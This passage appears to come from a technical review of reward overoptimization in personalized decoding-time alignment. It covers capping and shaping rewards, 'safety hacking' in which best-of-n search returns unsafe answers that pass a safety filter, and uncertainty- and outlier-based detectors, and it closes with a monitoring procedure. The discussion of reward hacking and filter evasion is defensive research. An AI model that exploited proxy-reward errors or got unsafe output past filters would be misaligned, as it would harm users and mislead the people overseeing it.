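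Combining scores is also difficult because Bradley-Terry scores can shift from prompt to prompt, and the shift can differ between models. The lowest of five scores may therefore come from the model with the lowest shift. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

An ensemble of user vectors for one user takes little compute or memory because each vector is only a handful of numbers. But if all members share the same features and the same fifteen comparisons, changing the random seed has no effect, because penalized logistic regression has a single best solution. Every member ends up with the same vector, and the estimated uncertainty is zero.

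Fitting each member to a different random sample of the user's comparisons can be misleading. In the example with five pairs, the short answer is always the informal one, so every sample leads to equal weights on brevity and informality. The size of the weights varies between members, but every member gives the short, formal answer exactly the same score as an average answer. A variance penalty would therefore not lower that answer's score, even though the comparisons give no evidence of how much the user would like it.

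A better ensemble would pull each member toward a different starting vector, drawn at random from the population's tastes. Where the user's comparisons are uninformative, each member would stay near its starting vector, so their disagreement would reflect the missing data. The ensemble would still miss any quality that the shared features leave out, such as accuracy, and every member could then be wrong in the same way.

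### Weighting models by how well they predict true scores

Instead of inferring reliability from disagreement, a developer can measure it. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several language models and reward models, with a weight for each. Their sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP, gives an answer a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(x,y)\Big)$$

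Here $s_i$ is the answer's log-probability if model $i$ is a language model, or its score if model $i$ is a reward model. In practice, the system draws candidates from one language model and chooses among them with weights adjusted for their having come from that model. The developer sets the weights $\omega_i$ by maximizing the true reward on a small calibration set and keeps them fixed afterward. The $\omega_i$ can be negative, so a model that is reliably wrong can still be useful.

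One experiment combined a language model that can read images with an artificial reward model whose accuracy the experimenters controlled, and tested them on multiple-choice science questions. After calibration on 200 examples, the combination generally did better than either model alone. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, its weight in the combination became negative and the combined accuracy rose again.

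A second experiment, on GSM8K, combined the likelihoods of four small language models and used no reward model. As the number of candidates grew to 200, SLOP generally improved more steadily than best-of-n with any one model's likelihood or with their unweighted sum. When the strongest of the four models wrote the candidates, all the methods scored within a few points of each other. Neither experiment tested a reward model trained on preferences, so the evidence that SLOP prevents hacking of such models is indirect.

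A negative weight could in principle help a user whose preferences are the opposite of a shared reward model's scores. But SLOP, like HedgeTune, requires true scores, which are hard to obtain for one user's taste. Calibrating on one user amounts to fitting another user vector with the models' scores as features, and with only fifteen comparisons, its weights would be as uncertain as those in any other user vector.

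### Capping and reshaping the reward

A cap is simpler because it needs no estimate of uncertainty. Replacing the reward $r$ with $\min(r, B)$ means the search gains nothing from scores above $B$. With a KL penalty, limiting rewards to between 0 and $B$ also limits how far the output can move from the reference model.

In the earlier example of the unusual user, the user's favourite style made up 1% of the reference model's output and had a reward of 3. Another 0.1% of answers had a flaw that gave them a proxy reward of 6 but a true reward of −3. At $\beta = 1$, the average true reward was −0.38. Capping the proxy reward at 3 removes the flawed answers' advantage over the favourite style and raises the average true reward to 0.45. With the same cap at $\beta = 0.5$, the user gets the favourite style 74% of the time and a flawed answer 7% of the time, and the average true reward is 2.0.

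However, this example puts the cap exactly at the highest score an answer can deserve. A cap at 6 would change nothing, and one at 1 would weaken the user's real preference along with the error. Because reward models can shift all the scores for a prompt, a cap that suits one prompt may be too high or too low for another.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a cap matters only when several candidates reach it. Those candidates tie, and the system picks one at random, much as Sriraman and Block's rule picks at random from the top-scoring fraction.

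*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, from February 2026, derives the bounded reward that would serve the user best. Wang and colleagues model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer first chooses a reward between 0 and $B$, anticipating that the language model will then maximize it with a KL penalty. The best reward gives $B$ to answers whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold equals the average value of the resulting output to the user, because making an answer more likely raises that average only if the answer is better than average.

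For example, suppose the reference model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. Using these values as rewards with $\beta = 1$ raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. Exaggerating the difference counteracts the reference model's influence, which is useful for people with unusual tastes.

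The system estimates a separate threshold for each prompt, using ten sampled answers in the main experiments. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the sharp step with a smooth curve so that a tiny difference in score doesn't flip the reward. They tested this on two token-level methods, ARGS and controlled decoding. On one dataset, the average reward under ARGS was 3.26 without shaping, 3.29 with a plain cap and 3.40 with the smoothed threshold. For controlled decoding, the figures were 3.10, 2.96 and 3.37, so the plain cap lowered the average reward. GPT-4 judged the threshold method's answers at least as good as those from unshaped rewards in 59% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the setting.

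But the theory behind the threshold assumes that the learned reward is the user's true reward. Only the bound limits the effect of errors. The threshold makes the search favor high-scoring answers more strongly, including those that score too high because the user vector is wrong.

### A shared safety model beside the personal reward

Some errors are too serious to judge by a score based on one person's taste. Fifteen comparisons about tone or length contain almost no information about whether an answer is dangerous, and a user may enjoy content that harms them or other people. A developer can instead train one safety model on labels from many people and use it for everyone.

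Adding the safety score to the personal reward is risky because a large enough personal reward can outweigh a low safety score. A filter avoids this problem by discarding every candidate that the safety model rejects. The system then returns the remaining candidate with the highest personal reward.

The filter will make mistakes, though, and Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that search can magnify them. They define safety hacking as returning an unsafe answer that passes the safety model. Drawing more candidates produces more such answers but also more safe ones, so the result depends on which group has the higher top scores. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer can. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500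 at least 99%.

The problem can arise even if unsafe answers score worse on average. In one simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed it, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe answers had lower true rewards but much noisier scores. With one draw, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe, and with 8,192 draws almost all were. Choosing randomly among the accepted answers kept the share of unsafe answers near its starting level.

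Wachi and colleagues then used 714 test prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For each prompt, they drew up to 256 answers from a seven-billion-parameter language model and filtered them with Llama Guard, a safety model. A separate classifier judged which answers were unsafe. As the number of draws increased from one to 256, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model and fell to 6.8% with another.

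The candidates and the filter were the same for both reward models, so only the ranking could explain the difference. At 256 draws, the filter left no safe candidate in 1.6% of cases with either model. An unsafe candidate outscored every safe one in another 11.7% of cases with the first model and 5.3% with the second.

Their proposed remedy limits how far the final choice can move from a random pick among the accepted answers. It caps the rewards and applies the same chi-squared penalty as Huang and colleagues' method, which bounds the rate of unsafe answers regardless of the number of draws. If 1% of accepted answers are unsafe and the coverage coefficient relative to the accepted answers is 2, that bound is about 11%.

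The remedy can't identify the unsafe answers the filter missed, and it isn't always safer than plain selection. With the second reward model, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at 256 draws, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Wachi and colleagues therefore also recommend better filters and reward models that don't give their highest scores to unsafe answers.

Personalization complicates that last recommendation because every user has a different reward model. Someone who likes dark humour or blunt advice may have a user vector that favours the answers a safety model is most likely to misclassify. The same filter could then be safe for most users and much less safe for a few, and an average over users might hide the difference. A developer could check for this by collecting answers that the filter wrongly accepts and using many user vectors to compare their scores with those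 of safe answers to the same prompts. This would require safety labels but no further choices from the users.

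## Detecting overoptimization without access to the true reward

Trained annotators can label answers for safety, but only the user knows whether an answer suits their taste. Developers therefore have to look for indirect signs that best-of-64 sampling has started to make a user's answers worse.

### Measurements that can't reveal a fall

The average proxy reward is useless for detecting overoptimization, because under best-of-$n$ it rises with $n$ regardless of the reward model's quality.

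A win rate is no better if the same reward model acts as the judge. Suppose the reward model picks the best of $n$ answers from the reference model, then compares it with one fresh answer from the same model. All $n+1$ answers come from the same distribution, so the fresh one has the highest score with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the win rate is $n/(n+1)$. That is 94.1% for 16 draws and 98.5% for 64. A reward model that assigned random scores would get the same win rates. GenARM's near-perfect win rate on Pref-LaMP, judged by its own score, was circular in the same way.

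KL divergence doesn't help detect overoptimization either. Under best-of-n, it is almost the same for a perfect reward model and a worthless one. With other methods, it can miss harmful changes. For example, Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that a switch to a flattering tone may add very little divergence.

### Distance and uncertainty inside the reward model

A useful signal of overoptimization must grow as the gap between proxy and true reward widens. The best evidence that distance in a reward model's feature space grows this way during search comes from caution, a method that penalizes answers whose features a second network predicts poorly. In tests by Yu and colleagues, this penalty prevented most of the drop in accuracy on grade-school math problems.

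Since prediction error improves selection this much, it might also detect overoptimization. A developer could plot the winning answer's average prediction error against $n$ and look for a sudden rise. But like the penalty, this check would also flag rare styles that some users love.

Another signal comes from the last layer, the list of numbers $e(x,y)$ that a reward model computes just before it produces a score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty of a score as

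$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{k}\sum_{y \in \{y_k^{+},\,y_k^{-}\}} e(x_k,y)\,e(x_k,y)^\top$$

The sum covers both answers in every training comparison, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the scale. An answer has low uncertainty if the training data contain many answers with similar features. The developer computes $M^{-1}$ once, so each new score takes little extra computation.

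Zhang and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about the proxy reward tracks overoptimization, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a seven-billion-parameter proxy. As they trained a language model against the proxy, the uncertainty rose along with the gap between proxy and gold scores, on both dialogue and Reddit summaries. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on the summaries. They took these measurements during reinforcement learning, not search.

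For a personalized model, the formula can understate uncertainty because it counts how often a feature appears in the data, even though a comparison is informative about a feature only if the two answers differ on it. Suppose all thirty answers in a user's fifteen comparisons were equally polite, with a politeness score of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainty about politeness falls from $b$ to $b/\sqrt{31}$, or $0.18b$, although the user never had to choose between a polite answer and a rude one. Building $M$ from the differences between answers would leave the uncertainty at $b$.

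Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested uncertainty at decoding time. They start from a trained reward model and approximate the plausible values of its adapter weights by a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. The variance of the score is then $g^\top \Sigma\, g$, where $g$ lists how much the score changes with each weight. In a model with a user vector, $g$ is the list of feature scores, so this is the same uncertainty that the user's covariance matrix gives.

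The proxy had 70 million parameters and chose among up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the proxy score reduced the fall in the gold score. The penalty also grew with the number of answers drawn, which a warning signal needs to do.

Later work has concentrated on which uncertainty estimates to trust. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives each answer a range of plausible scores and calls a prediction confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. It then counts confident mistakes, which matter most for detection because an uncertainty check would not flag them. The reward model's size and the model it was initialized from made more difference than the method of estimating uncertainty, and the paper recommends starting from a model already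 tuned for reward modelling. However, these measures use comparisons between existing answers, not answers selected by a long search.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) is closer to the personalized case. Its reward model infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations, so the uncertainty can depend on a particular user's demonstrations.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

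Many of a reward model's internal features have nothing to do with preference, so an unusual answer isn't necessarily a bad one. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to remove the irrelevant features. An encoder maps each answer to a normal distribution over vectors, and a small network predicts preferences from a sample from that distribution. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal. This favors keeping only the information that helps predict people's choices.

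Their Cluster Separation Index measures how far a batch of optimized answers has moved in this compressed space:

1. Group the optimized answers into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$.
2. Find the centre of each cluster and its distance $d_i$ to the nearest answer from the model before optimization.
3. Add up the distances, weighted by cluster size: $\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$.

For example, 100 answers in one cluster at a distance of 0.2 give an index of 20. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to $90 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 5 = 68$. Index values are comparable only between batches of the same size.

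When Miao and colleagues trained a language model against an ordinary reward model, the index rose sharply between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared at the same time, and GPT-4 labelled most of them as overoptimized. But GPT-4 checked for known faults, such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that missed the point. Its labels are weaker evidence than a gold score, and they couldn't show whether the index detects when a reward model misjudges a user's taste.

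A 2025 successor replaces the clusters with a statistical test. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of ordinary answers in the compressed space, then measure each optimized answer's squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance $D$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary answers vary little. If ordinary answers follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so the developer can flag any answer with a distance that fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would exceed. The share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

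In tests with four language models, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The link between outliers and answers that GPT-4 judged bad held on fifteen datasets. Euclidean and cosine distance didn't separate the bad answers clearly.

Miao and colleagues also found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's feature space did not reliably indicate reward hacking. This seems to conflict with the success of caution, which uses such a space. But Miao and colleagues relied on two-dimensional plots, while the tests of caution measured accuracy, and the badly formatted math answers in those tests may be unusually easy to spot.

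There is no evidence from search at decoding time for either version of the outlier test, but it would be simple to adapt the test to best-of-n by measuring how the share of outliers among the selected answers changes with $n$. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are outliers. If the reward model's scores were unrelated to whether an answer is an outlier, the search would select outliers 1% of the time at any $n$. If the reward model always scored outliers highest, the search would select them 47% of the time with 64 draws. A rising share would show that the search favors unusual answers, but not that the user dislikes them. The test could also miss a wrong user vector that leads the search to pick ordinary answers in the wrong style, since none of those answers might be outliers.

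### Support in the training data

The simplest measure of familiarity is the probability the reference model assigns to an answer. It detects overoptimization poorly in best-of-n because every candidate is sampled from that model, and because differences in probability often reflect length or phrasing. It may be more useful for token-level guidance, which can produce text that the reference model would almost never generate.

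A better question is whether the reward model's training data contained similar text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train a model to predict the next token in the answers from the preference dataset. They call a token supported if this model gives it a probability above zero, and an answer unsupported if it contains any unsupported token. (A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice the test needs a small cutoff.)

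They collected answers produced during reinforcement learning and paired each with an answer from the original model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the supported pairs, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but on only 58.10% of the unsupported pairs. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on. These results are direct evidence that the signal tracks the proxy's errors, but they come only from training.

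The rule is more likely to flag long answers, because a single unsupported token is enough to flag an answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, the rule flags 10% of 100-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore occur because the proxy is less accurate on long answers.

In personalization, the reward model's training data comes mostly from other people's comparisons. A test for out-of-distribution text can therefore detect text unlike any the shared features were trained on, but if a user has made only fifteen choices, it can't detect a preference that those choices didn't reveal.

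A developer can also use a stress test, described by Wang and colleagues, that alters either the format or the meaning of an answer and compares how much the score changes. If a high score disappears when a list is rewritten as a paragraph, the score came mainly from the format. That would be suspicious in a shared reward model, but in a personalized one it may reflect the user's actual preference for lists.

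### Evidence from outside the reward model

An independent judge, usually another language model, can compare thousands of answers cheaply. Miao and colleagues had no gold score, so they tracked GPT-4's win rate through training and saw it fall in the later stages with an ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers, and added human labelling. The 2024 *InfoRM* paper also reports that GPT-4's win rates changed with the wording of its instructions. Asking for each verdict twice, with the order reversed, helps with the order effect but not with the sensitivity to wording.

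Shared biases are more serious because they can hide the fall completely. Suppose that 10% of winning answers are padded at 16 draws and 40% at 64. The user prefers an unpadded winner to an ordinary answer 65% of the time, but a padded one only 40% of the time. The win rate according to the user therefore falls from 62.5% to 55%. If the judge also prefers unpadded winners 65% of the time but prefers padded ones 95% of the time, the win rate it reports rises from 68% to 77%. Collecting more verdicts would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. GPT-4o's strong preference for padded summaries on PreferenceHack suggests that such a judge is realistic.

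Comparisons held out of the reward model's training reflect the user's own taste, but most of them compare ordinary answers, so they can miss errors that appear only among the extreme answers a search returns. Holding out five of fifteen comparisons also removes a third of the training data, and the resulting accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

Text the user has already written can help detect overoptimization without any extra effort from them. If the winning answers become less similar to that text as the number of candidates $n$ grows, the search may be overoptimizing the reward model. This test works only for tasks where the user writes the same kind of text. It is also imperfect because overlap measures respond to wording more than to quality, and people don't always want to read what they would write. If the reward model learned to predict the same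 similarity measure, the test is also partly circular.

The most direct test is a blind comparison of the answers that the search would return. The system shows the user the best of 16 answers and the best of 64, unlabelled and in random order. A user who chooses quickly can still favour a flattering or polished answer and later regret it, but the main difficulty is collecting enough choices.

### How many comparisons it takes

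Suppose a user prefers the best-of-16 answer to an unsearched one 65% of the time, and the best-of-64 answer 55% of the time. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be these two win rates. To detect the difference with 80% probability, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the number of comparisons at each setting is about

$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.475}{0.01} \approx 370$$

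That is about 740 comparisons in total. With fifteen at each setting, the test would detect the fall only 9% of the time, hardly more often than it gives a false alarm. Fifteen would be enough only to detect a fall from 65% to about 20%.

Comparing the two winners directly is much more efficient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 65% and 55% against the same answer imply that the user prefers the first winner to the second about 60% of the time. Testing whether that share differs from 50% takes about 180 comparisons in total.

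| Fall in win rate | Comparisons with an unsearched answer, per setting | Direct comparisons of the two winners, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 65% to 60% | 1,470 | 690 |
| 65% to 55% | 370 | 180 |
| 65% to 45% | 93 | 50 |
| 65% to 35% | 40 | 23 |

Few users would answer even 180 such questions, so a developer has to combine choices from many people.

### What pooling recovers and hides

If each volunteer makes five direct comparisons, 180 comparisons would require 36 people, but the real number is higher because choices by the same person tend to be alike. The usual correction multiplies the total by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of choices per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two of those choices. It is therefore better to ask many people a few questions each. With $\rho = 0.1$, the developer needs about 250 comparisons from 50 people at five each, but more than 1,000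 from 22 people at fifty each.

Pooling comparisons across users estimates the average effect of more search, but it can miss harm to a minority. Suppose that going from 16 to 64 draws raises the win rate from 65% to 70% for four-fifths of users and lowers it to 45% for the rest. The average stays at 65%, so pooled comparisons would not reveal the decline, no matter how many were collected.

The same data can still show that users differ. If every user were indifferent between the two settings, chance alone would give individual results over fifteen direct comparisons a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. In this example the standard deviation would be about 16 points, and a hundred users would usually be enough to distinguish the two.

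Finding out which users are worse off is harder. A developer can shrink each user's result toward the average, as with user vectors. In this example, a user from the minority picks the best-of-64 answer about 31% of the time, and the average user about 51% of the time. After fifteen comparisons, the user's own result gets a weight of about 39%, so the typical estimate for this user is 43%. This is evidence that the user is worse off, but it isn't strong enough to justify much confidence.

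### A monitoring procedure

One pool of answers is enough to study every $n$ up to its size. Yang and colleagues used this shortcut, which averages over all the smaller pools that a developer could have drawn. If $N$ answers have ratings $q_1, \dots, q_N$, sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the estimated rating of best-of-n is

$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, q_i$$

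For example, if four answers have true ratings of 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 and 0.6 in order of increasing proxy score, the estimated true rating of the answer the proxy selects is 0.90 for one draw, 1.07 for two, 0.90 for three and 0.60 for four. Four ratings are therefore enough to show a rise and a fall for that prompt.

The following procedure is a synthesis of the evidence above and not a tested protocol. Its numbers are starting points.

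1. **Sweep $n$ offline.** Draw 256 answers to each of a few hundred varied prompts, and use the reward models of many different users to find the winners at each $n$. Plot the winners' length, last-layer uncertainty and share of outliers against $n$. A sudden rise is a reason to read the answers, and a flat line doesn't prove that the setting is safe.

2. **Pool outside judgements.** Ask about 50 volunteers to make five blind comparisons each between the winners at 4 and 16 draws, and repeat this for 16 and 64. Use answers personalized for the volunteer who judges them, and skip prompts where both settings return the same answer. An independent judge can look for faults that nearly everyone dislikes, once the developer has checked its verdicts against the volunteers' choices.

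3. **Set $n$ by how much data a user has given.** Run the second step separately for volunteers with, say, 5, 15 and 50 recorded comparisons, and give new users the setting that worked for the matching group. (If volunteers rate answers instead, HedgeTune can calculate the setting.) When the results are unclear, choose the smaller $n$, since a few draws usually provide most of the gain. Confirm the choice with fresh judgements, because the setting with the best measured result is likely to owe some of its lead to luck.

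4. **Look for users who differ from their group.** Show each user an occasional blind comparison between the current setting and a smaller one, and shrink the result toward the group's average. Lower $n$ for a user whose estimate clearly favours the smaller setting. Check the groups for a wide spread of results as well as for a low average.

5. **Recheck as tastes change.** Before adding a user's new choices to the training data, test how well the reward model predicts them. Detecting a fall in accuracy from a well-established 70% to 50% takes about 44 choices. A user who makes one comparison a day would need six weeks to supply them, so if recent predictions look poor, the system should reduce $n$ and ask for more comparisons before the result is conclusive. Repeat the pooled tests whenever the reference model or the shared features change.
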